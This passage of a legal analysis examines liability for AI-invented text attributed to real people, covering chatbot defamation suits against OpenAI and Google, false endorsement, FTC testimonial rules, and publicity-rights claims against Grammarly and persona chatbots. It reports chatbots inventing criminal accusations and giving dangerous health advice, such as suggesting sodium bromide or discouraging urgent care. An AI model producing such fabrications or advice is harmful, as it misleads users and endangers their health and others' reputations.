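Walters sued anyway and lost on three independent grounds, the first being that the output had no defamatory meaning. The court asked whether a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the output as fact. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up. He had seen OpenAI's general warnings, and during the conversation ChatGPT had told him that it couldn't read the link and that the lawsuit was more recent than its training data. Dori (2025), in *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI*, notes that the court also cited an expert who partly blamed Riehl's prompting and his choice to ignore the warnings. Riehl's own disbelief decided the question. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats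 Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, reads the ruling to mean that the output wasn't defamatory because its only reader didn't believe it.

The warnings affect what a reasonable person would have believed, while Riehl's disbelief shows what he actually believed. A fan talking to the Venning chatbot in version D differs from Riehl on both counts. She has no document to check the diary against and has never caught the chatbot in an error. A line at the bottom of the screen may say that AI can make mistakes, but the chatbot has just told her that she is talking to Venning.

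The second ground was fault. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all when it knew the program would sometimes invent things. The court replied that this argument would make OpenAI liable for every error, no matter how careful it had been. Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently, and he didn't rebut OpenAI's expert, who testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors. Because he failed to prove negligence, he could not prove actual malice either.

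Walters had tried to use the warnings against OpenAI. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* quotes his argument that a company that keeps telling users its statements are unreliable is plainly aware that it is circulating false information. But actual malice concerns a particular statement. OpenAI knew that some of ChatGPT's answers would be wrong, but it had no way of knowing that this one would be. The argument looks stronger for celebrity diaries. If a user asks a model to describe an actress's meals in her voice and the model has no information about them, nearly every detail will be invented, and a company that offers this as a service can predict that.

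The third ground was damages. Walters conceded under oath that the output hadn't harmed him, and he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction, which Georgia law requires before a court can award punitive damages.

Goldman thinks the case was so weak that we can learn only a little from it. He points out that if disclaimers like OpenAI's are always enough, lawsuits over invented chatbot text have no future. The court also never had to decide whether a chatbot's reply counts as publication. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, OpenAI argued early on that it doesn't, and the court let the case continue without explaining why.

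The court held that Walters was a public figure partly because his large audience gave him a way to answer false statements. By that reasoning, Venning's ability to issue a denial counts in law as a reason to make her prove more, even though having to issue one is among her injuries.

### Starbuck against Meta and Google

The conservative activist Robby Starbuck has gone further than Walters. He first sued Meta, whose chatbot had said he took part in the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. The Verge's *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on* reports that Meta settled in August 2025 and hired him to advise on political bias in its AI. Because of the settlement, no court ruled on the claim.

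That October he sued Google in Delaware for $15 million. He listed 22 statements by Google's AI tools, including that he had sexually assaulted women, had a criminal record and had shot a man in the leg. On 24 July 2026, Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*.

Her ruling does not mean that Google defamed him, because at this stage a Delaware judge accepts the plaintiff's account of the facts and asks only whether he could conceivably win. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) calls this standard unusually permissive. Google had also agreed to assume, for this motion only, that AI output can be defamatory. Even so, Adams treated several points differently from the Georgia court. In Delaware a plaintiff needn't show that the recipient believed the statement, so the claim would not fail merely because a reader, like Riehl, was sceptical. She also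 declined to consider Google's disclaimers until there was evidence of their wording and of who had seen them.

The biggest difference was that Starbuck had given Google notice. He complained publicly to the company in December 2023 and February 2024, then wrote to its legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025. All 22 statements came after those letters. Adams held that ignoring such complaints could support a finding of actual malice, although Starbuck will eventually have to show that the particular people responsible for the output knew. Similarly, if Venning writes to the operator of a chatbot that uses her name, specifying what is false, the operator will find it much harder to claim later that it didn't know. She should also collect evidence that other people saw the text, because prompting the chatbot herself shows only what it can produce, not that it published anything to anyone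 else.

Some of Starbuck's evidence is the chatbot's own output. He alleges that Google's AI admitted to giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and to having a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people like him. Google objected that he can't call the AI a habitual liar and then rely on its confession. Adams called the theory of deliberate bias sensational but let it stand until the parties have exchanged evidence. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, has since examined the theory as a way of proving actual malice. A chatbot's confession is a weak basis for a case because chatbots readily produce exact numbers without data to support them, and the right questions can easily draw out an admission of bias.

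As of late 2025, no US court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot, according to The Verge. Claims Journal (2026) quotes Adams describing the dispute as "a new frontier for defamation law", but it is old-fashioned in one respect, because a false accusation of rape undoubtedly damages a reputation. Walters and Starbuck both sued over accusations of crimes that a chatbot made in the third person. When a chatbot writes as a celebrity, the words it invents are usually much more pleasant than these accusations.

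### When the invention is harmless or flattering

The invented Esquire interview portrays Mackenyu as modest, hard-working and devoted to his family. If an invention leaves a star's reputation unchanged or improves it, it is fair to ask how it has harmed him. In defamation law this objection is close to decisive, because a claim requires damage to reputation.

Invented words can harm the person named even when they are flattering. In the 1960s the baseball pitcher Warren Spahn sued over an unauthorised children's biography that was full of invented conversations and credited him with a Bronze Star he had never won. New York's highest court upheld his victory under the state's privacy statute in 1967. False praise can humiliate a person in front of people who know the truth, as those who had served with Spahn would have. It also gives the public an account of him that he didn't choose. If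 Mackenyu now says that he never wanted to make his father proud, he will seem to be contradicting himself.

False light is the US claim that comes closest to covering this, and it requires no damage to reputation. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American law that judges often follow, says the claim can cover false "characteristics, conduct or beliefs". That would include an opinion Venning never held, which defamation law handles badly if the opinion is respectable.

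But the portrayal must also be highly offensive, and most lifestyle text is not. The Restatement limits the claim to major misrepresentations of a person's character, history, activities or beliefs. A made-up detail about lemon water would not qualify, but a made-up account of how Venning grieved for her mother might, as might a diary that described her fasting when she was known to be recovering from anorexia.

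In de Havilland v. FX Networks (2018), a California appeals court rejected the actress Olivia de Havilland's false light claim over the television drama *Feud*. In the series, Catherine Zeta-Jones plays de Havilland, who gives an interview that never took place and calls her sister a "bitch". The court thought that viewers would recognise the interview as a dramatic device, that the portrayal as a whole was admiring, and that a reasonable person would not find it highly offensive. The first reason may not apply to a written diary, which is harder to recognise as fiction than a scene played by a well-known actress. The other two would count against most celebrities who complained about invented words that flattered them.

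False light also requires publicity, meaning that the text has to reach the public at large, or enough people that it is bound to become public knowledge. A magazine meets this requirement, but a persona chatbot that gives each of ten thousand fans a different diary may never meet it, because each invention reaches only one fan. Public figures generally have to prove actual malice in false light claims too.

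The last obstacle to a false light claim is the "(AI)" label, because readers who understand that Mackenyu never spoke about his father in the interview do not get a false picture of him, even if they find the passage distasteful. False light would therefore probably not have helped him against Esquire Singapore, even in an American court. It could help against someone who copied the answer and posted it without the label.

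Several states don't recognise false light claims. Courts in Texas and Florida have rejected them, largely because they overlap with defamation while giving speakers less protection, and New York allows only the narrower claims in its privacy statute. An actress who sues in one of those states over a flattering invented diary will usually have to show that someone used her name to sell something.

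## Readers who rely on the text, and the law of false endorsement

The supplement company in version C does use Clara Venning's name to sell something, and its page can hurt its customers as well as her. A reader notices the diary because Venning's name is on it, and trusts the line about Verdalin because she seems to have tried the capsules. The reader then buys them or starts to fast, and ends up poorer or ill. Most people who see the page won't get that far, but it costs almost nothing to make, so the company needs very few buyers. If a million people see it and one in a thousand spends $100, the company takes in $100,000.

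Nobody seems to have followed readers through this whole sequence using text that a language model wrote under a celebrity's name. Researchers have measured the separate steps only in studies of real celebrities, fakes written by people, video or ordinary chatbots.

### What a famous name does to readers

A Twitter experiment comes closest to isolating what a name adds to written text. For *When Celebrities Speak* (2019), Alatas, Chandrasekhar and colleagues recruited 46 celebrities and organisations in Indonesia with a combined 7.8 million followers. The participants let the researchers post messages promoting vaccination from their accounts at random times. Twitter displayed the original author of a forwarded message but not everyone who had passed it on, so users sometimes saw a celebrity's name on a message and sometimes only an ordinary person's. They were far more likely to like or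 forward a message if they could see that it came from a celebrity. Citing a source for the health information made messages spread less. There was only suggestive evidence that the campaign changed anyone's beliefs about vaccines, so the experiment is more informative about attention than about trust.

A real first-person article by an actress has changed people's health decisions. In May 2013 Angelina Jolie wrote in the New York Times that she had had both breasts removed because she carried a gene mutation that greatly raises the risk of breast cancer. Desai and Jena (2016), in *Do celebrity endorsements matter?*, examined the insurance claims of more than nine million American women. The daily rate of genetic testing rose about 60%, from 0.71 per 100,000 women in the 15 working days before the article to 1.13 in the 15 working days after it. There was no such rise in the same weeks of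 2012.

The extra tests don't seem to have gone to the women who needed them most. The overall mastectomy rate did not change, and the share of tested women who had a mastectomy within 60 days fell from 10% to 7%, which suggests many of the additional women tested were at low risk. Jolie's article was true, and she had taken medical advice. An invented diary would also reach readers indiscriminately, including people with diabetes whose medication makes an eighteen-hour fast dangerous.

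In the best experiment on food, reported in *Social Media Influencer Marketing and Children's Food Intake*, Coates, Hardman and colleagues (2019) showed 176 children aged 9 to 11 mock Instagram pages of popular video bloggers and then offered them snacks. Children who had seen the bloggers with unhealthy snacks ate 448 kilocalories on average, compared with 357 for those who had seen them with things other than food. Seeing the bloggers with healthy snacks made no significant difference. This is slightly reassuring about Venning's fish and greens, although the study measured only one sitting and did not test advice to eat less.

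A famous name does not reliably help an advertisement. Knoll and Matthes (2017) combined 46 studies with 10,357 participants in *The effectiveness of celebrity endorsements* and found large effects in both directions. The best results came from male actors who suited the product and endorsed it implicitly, and the worst from female models who didn't suit it and endorsed it explicitly. Celebrity endorsements were also less effective than quality seals and awards. Real endorsements require the celebrity's agreement, but a seller who invents one can choose any celebrity who suits the product and write a passage in which the celebrity mentions using it without recommending it.

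All of these people were responding to real celebrities. The experiments on imitation suggest that many readers would believe an invented diary is genuine. There is no obvious reason those readers would react differently, but this is an inference.

### Money lost to fake endorsements

Official statistics rarely count fake celebrity endorsements separately. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, recorded $12.5 billion in reported fraud losses for 2024, but it does not list celebrity endorsements among its main categories.

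In 2018, before convincing fake video was common, Australia's consumer regulator published a separate count of scams using celebrity endorsements. Its Scamwatch service had received almost 200 reports of them that year, with losses of more than A$142,000. Many of the advertisements sold skin creams or weight-loss pills through a "free trial" that turned into a costly subscription. Most victims lost between A$100 and A$500, though one lost more than A$50,000 to a fake investment scheme.

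These sums are small because few people report losing a few hundred dollars over a face cream. In a 2018 investigation, the Better Business Bureau, a private American organisation that handles complaints about companies, put the average loss in free-trial schemes at $186. It also estimated that consumers had lost more than $1.3 billion to the schemes the FTC had brought cases against over ten years. These schemes commonly used fake celebrity endorsements, often in invented news articles, but nobody knows how many people would have bought the product without them.

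More recent figures cover both text and video. Australians reported losing more than A$8 million to fake online trading platforms in 2023, and the authorities warned that such scams were using deepfake videos of public figures. A written diary is probably less suited to selling an investment scheme than a supplement, but it would fit the older free-trial schemes almost exactly. A language model can write a new diary for every product and every celebrity.

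### Health advice from chatbots

Most of the evidence on health comes from ordinary chatbots that are not imitating anyone. In a 2024 poll by KFF, an American health policy organisation, 17% of US adults, and 25% of those under 30, said they used a chatbot at least once a month for health information or advice.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, classified about 1.1 million conversations. Health, fitness, beauty and self-care made up 5.7% of the messages, and games and role-play made up 0.4%. ChatGPT was handling 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, so these shares come to roughly a billion and 72 million messages a week, respectively. Only some of the role-play can have involved real celebrities. The study did not cover role-play services such as Character.ai, so it can't show how many people ask a celebrity persona for diet advice.

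People also seem to trust language models' answers too much. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 300 people to judge medical answers from doctors and from a language model. Participants found even the model's inaccurate answers about as trustworthy as the doctors', and said they would be inclined to follow them. People don't always do what they say they would in a survey, but some people do act on such advice.

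*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, describes the best documented injury. A 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride out of his diet consulted ChatGPT, then replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He arrived at hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, developed hallucinations and stayed for three weeks. His doctors never saw the conversation, but when they put a similar question to an older version of ChatGPT, it named bromide as a substitute for chloride. The answer included a remark that context mattered but no specific health warning.

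Dupré (2026), in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*, reports that a family is suing OpenAI over the death of a user who, they say, stopped taking her epilepsy medication on ChatGPT's advice. No such case seems to have involved a celebrity persona. A persona might do more harm, because fans trust the star as well as the software, or less, because they know the star is not a doctor.

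### False endorsement under the Lanham Act

Section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, the main US trademark statute, covers more than registered trademarks. It forbids using a name or a false statement in connection with goods or services in a way that is likely to confuse people about whether another person is connected with them or approves of them. Venning's claim over version C would rest on that part of the section.

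She would not face most of the obstacles that made a defamation claim so difficult. She would not have to show actual malice or damage to her reputation, and the accuracy of the diary would hardly matter. Even if every detail were true, including the two capsules at lunch, the page would still falsely suggest that she had agreed to advertise Verdalin.

She does have to show that confusion is likely. The federal appeals court for California and other western states set out a list of factors for celebrity cases in Downing v. Abercrombie & Fitch (2001), and courts elsewhere use similar lists. They include:

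- how well the product's likely buyers know the celebrity
- whether her fame has anything to do with the product
- how closely the advertisement resembles her
- whether anyone was actually confused
- how carefully people shop for such a product
- why the seller chose her

Nearly all of them count against Version C. The page uses Venning's exact name, which the company chose on purpose. People who read actresses' food diaries are likely buyers of supplements, and few shoppers research capsules as carefully as they would a car. Customer messages asking whether Venning still takes Verdalin and a survey of people shown the page would both be useful evidence.

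The seller can be sued even without using a photograph or recording. In *Gervin v. Ralph Lauren* (2023), the plaintiff accuses the fashion company of implying his endorsement to profit from his name. Proskauer's *Harlem Globetrotters Playing Defense in NIL Suit* describes a claim based on a first name alone, in which former Globetrotter Lynette Woodard argues that the team's "Lynette" sweatsuit suggested she endorsed it. These are allegations, and a first name identifies someone much less clearly than "Clara Venning" above a diary about her daughter and her dinner.

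Venning can sue even if she has never endorsed anything. The singer Tom Waits refused on principle to appear in commercials, and in 1988 the snack company Frito-Lay hired someone to imitate his voice in one. In Waits v. Frito-Lay (1992), an appeals court accepted that false endorsement law protected his commercial interest in his identity, although it struck out the separate damages for that claim because they duplicated others. Less famous people may find it harder to bring this claim. In Lehrman v. Lovo (2025), a New York court dismissed the Lanham Act claims of two voice actors against a company that sold AI copies of their voices.

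The people who bought Verdalin can't sue under the Lanham Act. The Supreme Court said in Lexmark v. Static Control (2014) that a consumer tricked into buying a disappointing product may have suffered a real injury, but that the Act protects only those with commercial interests at stake. If Venning wins, the court can stop the advertisement and award her damages or the seller's profits, but the buyers get none of that money. They can use state consumer protection laws, several of which forbid false claims that someone sponsors or approves of a product, but they first have to find the seller, and few people hire a lawyer to recover $186.

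Section 43(a) also leaves wide room for creative and journalistic work. Under the test from Rogers v. Grimaldi (1989), which concerned a film title that used Ginger Rogers's first name, a work may generally use a celebrity's name if the name is relevant to the work and the work doesn't explicitly mislead people about who is behind it. The American football player Jim Brown lost a false endorsement claim over a video game that used his likeness, and Crowell & Moring's *After Being Tripped Up By the Lanham Act* reports that he then tried a right of publicity claim. Another former player, Mark Gastineau, sued over a documentary that showed him in an angry encounter with the quarterback Brett Favre. Engelmayer (2026) dismissed the case, including its Lanham Act claim, in *Gastineau v. ESPN*. The magazine in version B would rely on the same protection. Its label also helps here, because telling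 readers that AI wrote the diary does not explicitly mislead them about Venning's involvement.

### LeBron James and the Bron app

In November 2026 the basketball player LeBron James sued PlayVision, a California start-up, and its founders, Anish Gupta and Marc Zoghby. The case resembles version C, although the endorsement he complains about was a video. PlayVision makes an app for researching sports bets and called it Bron, which is James's nickname.

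PlayVision released a promotional video on 4 November, according to Grace L.'s *LeBron James Sues Bron App for Using AI Voice* (2026). It showed an AI-generated man with James's tattoos and a voice like his looking through bets in a locker room, wearing a number 23 jersey with "Bron" on the back. EconoTimes' *LeBron James Sues PlayVision Over AI Ad Allegedly Using His Likeness* (2026) reports that, according to the lawsuit, the video drew about a million views on X in its first day. On 5 November, James's lawyers demanded that the company stop. PlayVision took the video off its own accounts and promised to rename the app, but when James sued on 17 November, other people's copies were still online and the app was still called Bron.

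He is asking the court to bar the use of his name and to award him the money PlayVision has made, plus damages that include the fair market value of his endorsement. His claims rest on his publicity rights and trademarks, according to an Associated Press report in The Akron Legal News, which quotes the complaint's allegation that the founders "intentionally created the false impression" that he endorsed the app. A court has not yet decided whether they did.

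A written version of the advertisement would raise most of the same issues. If PlayVision had published a paragraph in which James says he checks Bron before every game, his tattoos and voice would be absent, but the company would still be using his name, claiming that he uses the product and profiting from it. James might have an easier argument about confusion, because text lacks the visual errors that sometimes show viewers that a video is artificial.

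The harm James describes also depends on what the imitation does, not on how it looks. NBA rules forbid players to bet on NBA games, and the video showed him considering such bets. Inquisitr's *LeBron James sues Bron over 'willful, bad-faith tactic' using his AI likeness* (2026) quotes the complaint as saying that any hint of this is "far from a trivial matter". James also has an exclusive agreement with the prediction market Polymarket, but according to Grace L., the video mentioned Kalshi, another prediction market. An invented endorsement can therefore make a star appear to break both his profession's rules and a contract. Venning would have the same problem if she were already the face of a rival supplement.

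A win for James may not deter other companies. The complaint alleges that the founders expected the publicity to be worth more than any legal trouble, and Inquisitr quotes James's media adviser saying they wanted a cease-and-desist letter "in order to make it a story". PlayVision had not replied to reporters' requests for comment. If the allegation is right, the lawsuit has given an unknown app far more attention than the video did. Large damages would change that calculation, but only for companies that can pay them and that James can find.

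### The FTC's rules on endorsements

The FTC can act for the buyers whom the Lanham Act leaves out. Its general power comes from a statutory ban on deceptive business practices, and its *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) explain how it applies that ban. The Guides are not binding, so if the FTC takes an advertiser to court, it has to prove that the advertisement broke the statute.

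For the FTC, an endorsement is a promotional message that consumers are likely to take as the opinion or experience of someone other than the advertiser. The endorser need only "appear to be" an individual with such a view, so Venning counts as the endorser of Verdalin although she has never heard of it. Version C then breaks several of the Guides' principles:

- An endorsement must reflect the endorser's honest opinion or experience. Venning has no opinion of Verdalin.
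- If an advertisement says that the endorser uses the product, she must really have been using it when she gave the endorsement. The diary has her taking two capsules a day.
- An advertiser may paraphrase an endorser, but not if it presents the words as exact, for example with quotation marks. The company presents the diary as her own words.
- An advertiser may not have an endorser make a claim that would be deceptive coming from the advertiser itself. If Verdalin doesn't prevent an afternoon slump, the company can't have Venning say that it does.

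The company may be liable even when the endorser isn't, including when the endorser did nothing. Advertising agencies and similar middlemen may also be liable if they knew or should have known that an endorsement was deceptive.

A label could change the result, but only if it were hard to miss. The Guides reject disclosures that readers can see only after clicking a link marked "more", and disclosures in small, pale text that competes with other text. They also say that nothing else in the message should contradict the disclosure, and small print saying that AI wrote the diary would conflict with the heading "Clara Venning in her own words". If the company stated prominently that Venning had no connection with the product, consumers might no longer take the diary as her view, in which case it would stop being an endorsement and lose most of its value to the company.

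Since 21 October 2024 the FTC has also had a binding rule, the *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), which bans fake customer reviews and explicitly covers celebrity testimonials. A business may not write, create or sell a celebrity testimonial that materially misrepresents whether the celebrity exists, whether she used the product, or what her experience of it was. It also may not spread such a testimonial about its own products if it knew or should have known that the testimonial was false. The celebrity need only be "purportedly giving" the testimonial. The rule applies regardless of how the text was written, so it treats a company that has a language model invent Venning's lunch the same as one that hires a copywriter to do it.

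The FTC rule's wording may allow a company to invent a testimonial that happens to be true. Suppose Venning takes Verdalin and finds that it helps her through the afternoon, and the company, unaware of this, has a model write the diary. The testimonial misrepresents neither her use of the product nor her experience with it. The company has still invented quotations, contrary to the Guides, and suggested an approval she never gave, which is the core of her Lanham Act claim. The rule protects buyers from false claims about an endorser's experience, but Venning also wants protection from true statements falsely attributed to her.

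The rule makes it easier for the FTC to get money. In AMG Capital Management v. FTC (2021), the Supreme Court took away the legal route the agency had most often used to recover consumers' losses. When a business violates a rule, the FTC can still ask a court to order refunds and, if the business knew or should have known that it was acting illegally, to impose penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. But the agency may collect only a small part of a judgment. In 2017 it settled with Tarr Inc. and other internet marketers, whom it accused of selling weight-loss and anti-wrinkle products with made-up celebrity endorsements and sham news sites. The judgment was for $179 million, of which the marketers had to pay $6.4 million.

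Enforcement of the new rule started slowly. In December 2025 the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies about possible violations. It does not appear to have brought a case over a celebrity testimonial that a language model wrote. Its order against the AI writing tool Rytr concerned customer reviews, and it later withdrew that order. Buyers can't enforce the rule themselves, so a deceived customer depends on the agency to act.

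### When there is nothing for sale

If the company removed the two Verdalin capsules and the order button from its page, nearly all of this law would no longer apply, though the advice to fast for eighteen hours would be just as risky. The diary would not be promoting a product, so the FTC's Guides and its rule would not cover it, and Venning's name would not be falsely attached to any goods.

Version D, the persona chatbot, is less clear. An operator who charges fans to talk to "Clara Venning" is using her name to sell a service. Venning could argue that fans will think she approved the chatbot, much as James argues about the Bron app. Her argument is weaker if a hobbyist runs the chatbot for free. In version A, where a fan makes a private request, the fan may pay for the chatbot, but nobody is using Venning's name to sell it.

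Someone who falls ill after following free advice would have to sue over the advice itself, and American courts have been unsympathetic to such claims against publishers. The best-known case is Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991). Two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat, and became so ill that both needed liver transplants. They sued Putnam, which had bought copies from a British publisher and distributed them in the United States but had not written or edited the book.

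The appeals court rejected the product liability claim because product liability, which makes sellers pay for defective goods even if they were careful, applies to physical things and not to the ideas in a book. The court thought the mushroom guide differed from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, because a chart is a tool like a compass and the guide was more like a book about how to use one. It also rejected the buyers' negligence claim against Putnam, holding that a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of what it publishes unless it takes on that duty. The court worried that the threat of liability would discourage people from publishing useful books.

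On this reasoning, a reader who faints after copying the diary in version B would almost certainly lose a lawsuit against the magazine. If a guide that tells people which mushrooms to eat creates no liability, an actress's account of her own mealtimes is unlikely to. A publisher may be liable, however, if it vouches for a product. In Hanberry v. Hearst (1969), a California court allowed a woman who had slipped in new shoes to sue the magazine Good Housekeeping, which had given them its seal of approval. That seal was the magazine's own promise about the shoes, whereas the magazine in version B makes no promise about the diary and labels it as written by a machine.

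### Whether a chatbot is more than a book

A chatbot differs from the mushroom guide in ways that might matter to a court. The provider's own system generates the answer, whereas Putnam distributed a book that other people wrote. A chatbot can also prompt a user for symptoms and give instructions specific to that user, while the guide gave every reader the same text. The court in Winter also suggested that software that fails to work as intended might count as a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.ai over a teenager's suicide, to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the distinction.

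A lawsuit filed on 22 July 2026 tests the question for health advice. Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor from Florida whose name is easily confused with that of the mushroom case, alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking urgent care and so delayed his treatment for a life-threatening pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The News International's *OpenAI sued after ChatGPT's health advice led to medical emergency, lawsuit claims* (2026) reports that he is suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Jezebel's *OpenAI Faces Its First Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Offering Near-Deadly Medical Advice* (2026) calls the case the first of its kind.

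Some of the alleged advice was tailored to the pastor who received it. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* says that ChatGPT often mixed spiritual guidance into its medical advice, and Jezebel quotes one reply: "God did not design your body to endlessly fail." A book cannot change its wording to suit the person reading it. A celebrity persona draws on the reader's trust in a similar way, but it uses the voice of a real person.

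Winters accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence and of failing to protect users, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) reports a second lawsuit that makes a similar argument about mental health treatment. The licence argument is a way around Winter v. Putnam, because OpenAI owes each reader care if ChatGPT is like a doctor, but very little if it is like a book. These are only allegations so far, and a court may well decide that ChatGPT is like neither.

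The argument doesn't fit a celebrity persona well. The Venning chatbot in version D says it is an actress, and actresses can talk about their diets without a medical licence. The argument would fit better if a fan described chest pains and the chatbot told her to keep fasting, or if the persona imitated a famous doctor. A fan who asked how long a beginner should fast might do better with an ordinary negligence claim. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, someone who carelessly gives false information can be liable for physical harm to a person who reasonably relies on it. The operator would reply that no reasonable person takes medical instructions from an actress. But many of Jolie's readers had the test without treating what she wrote as instructions.

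Proving what caused the harm would also be difficult. Winters can presumably produce his conversations with ChatGPT, whereas the doctors in the bromide case never saw their patient's. A reader of a published diary has only the diary as evidence, and it contains the line "I fast for eighteen hours a day" but no advice that anyone else do it.

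## The right of publicity applied to written text

Clara Venning has little chance of winning a defamation case over an invented diary that makes her look good, and a reader who falls ill after copying it has little chance in court either. The right of publicity avoids most of the difficulties of a defamation claim because it protects Venning's control over the commercial use of her identity. She has to prove that somebody used her identity without permission, and usually that they did it to make money. She can win even if the text is true, does no harm to her reputation and misleads nobody.

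### The claim in California and New York

California recognises the right in two forms. The older one comes from court decisions. Authors Alliance's *Will the Grammarly Lawsuit Show Us Yet Another Area Where Existing Law*, a post by an American writers' organisation, lists four things that a plaintiff has to prove:

1. The defendant used the plaintiff's identity.
2. The use was to the defendant's advantage, commercially or otherwise.
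3. The plaintiff did not consent.
4. The plaintiff suffered an injury as a result.

Version C, the supplement company's sales page, meets all four elements. The company put Venning's name on the diary, gained a sales pitch, never asked her and paid her nothing. The missing fee counts as an injury even though the diary is bland.

The other form is a statute, section 3344 of the California Civil Code, which dates from 1971. It covers only a person's name, voice, signature, photograph and likeness. The defendant must have knowingly used one of these on or in products, or to advertise or sell products or services. The older, court-made claim does not require knowledge. If a company's software inserted Venning's name into an advertisement and nobody there noticed, the company might avoid liability under section 3344 but would still face the court-made claim. Plaintiffs often bring both claims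 because the statute guarantees a minimum payment and makes the losing side pay the winner's legal fees.

New York's right of publicity exists only by statute, because the state's highest court refused to create one. In 1902 the court rejected a claim by Abigail Roberson, whose portrait had appeared without her consent on posters advertising flour. The decision was unpopular, and the legislature responded with what are now sections 50 and 51 of the Civil Rights Law. Section 50 makes it a misdemeanour to use a living person's name, portrait, picture, likeness or voice for advertising or trade without written consent. Section 51 lets that person sue for damages and an injunction, a court order to stop the use.

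If Venning had agreed over the phone to let the Verdalin company use her name, that might defeat her claim in California, where consent doesn't have to be in writing, but not in New York, where it does. Schneider (2026), in *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue*, notes that most courts apply the law of the state where the celebrity lives, so a company selling nationwide can't choose which state's rules apply.

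### Grammarly's Expert Review

Julia Angwin, the journalist who objected to AI editing advice under her name, is suing Superhuman, which owns the writing tool Grammarly. Her case tests these rules on written text alone, without a cloned voice or a faked face. Angwin's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) describes the editing feature in detail.

Grammarly launched Expert Review in August 2025 for customers who paid $12 a month. When a customer submitted a draft, the program displayed a message that it was "finding experts to review your piece". It also displayed a message that it was applying ideas from an expert, such as Julia Angwin, with a summary of that expert's career. Comments such as "Sharpen the opening" and "Lead with personal stake" then appeared under the expert's name beside particular passages. Clicking on a comment opened a longer suggestion, which Grammarly described as "inspired"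 by the expert, and a button for inserting a sample rewrite.

The experts included the novelist Stephen King, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, the technology journalists Kara Swisher and Kashmir Hill, and Julie Brill, a former commissioner of the FTC. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* adds the psychologist Steven Pinker and some lesser-known academics, and reports that some of the people imitated were dead. Section 50 protects only living people, so it would not help those who had died.

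Angwin says that Grammarly neither asked these people nor told them. She found out from an article that Casey Newton, another of the unwitting experts, published on 9 March 2026. Two days later she sued in federal court in New York, on behalf of herself and everyone else in the United States whose name the feature had used without consent. She believes there are at least hundreds of them. She makes four claims:

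- misappropriation under California's court-made law
- violation of section 3344
- violation of New York's sections 50 and 51
- unjust enrichment, which would force Superhuman to hand over gains that it would be unfair to keep

Superhuman disabled Expert Review on the day Angwin sued, according to Schneider. The A.V. Club's *Grammarly ditches "Expert Review" after expert rebellion and class action suit* quotes the company as saying it "fell short". But its chief executive called the claims "without merit", AllMind reports, and the company plans to defend itself. Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) lists the case before Judge John G. Koeltl, but there seems to have been no ruling on the claims.

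Superhuman's best argument probably rests on the phrase "inspired by". The company could say that it analysed Angwin's published work, drew lessons from it and truthfully named the source, as a writing manual might. No one needs a journalist's permission to explain how she writes. But a manual would name Angwin to tell readers about her work, whereas much of the advice in Expert Review could have come from anyone. Authors Alliance quotes Newton, who found that the imitation of the investigative journalist John Carreyrou gave "only the most anodyne of advice". The less the advice draws on the named person's work, the more it looks as though Grammarly was using the name to make ordinary software seem worth paying for.

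The phrase also helps Superhuman less here than it would in a case about deception. Even customers who realised that Angwin had not read their drafts were paying for a product that used her name without her consent.

Angwin also has a plausible injury. She wasn't paid, and she objected to a suggestion, made under her name, to replace a factual sentence with a story about an invented person. A journalist who took that advice could lose their job. Authors Alliance thinks she is likely to have a good case, and cites it as a reason for caution about new federal law. She does seems likely to have a good case on the court-made claim. The section 3344 claim could be harder if the software chose the experts automatically, because Superhuman might then deny that anyone there knowingly used her name in particular.

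### Tony Robbins and the YesChat chatbots

The writing tool Grammarly sold would have worked without any famous names, but a persona chatbot has much less to offer without the name. The motivational speaker Tony Robbins sued over several such chatbots in 2025. Maddaus (2025) reports in *Tony Robbins Sues Over Unauthorized AI Chatbots* that Robbins's lawyer, Brian Wolf, knew of no earlier suit like it.

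YesChat charged $8 to $40 a month for access to 200,000 chatbots. Two of them used the name of the comedian Larry David, one for unleashing the customer's "inner cynic" and the other for exploring Jewish wisdom. Gauci (2025), in *Tony Robbins vs YesChat.AI*, counts at least eleven that imitated Robbins, with names such as "Talk to Tony Robbins" and "Tony Robbins GPT". Robbins's authorised clone cost $99 a month, more than twice YesChat's highest price.

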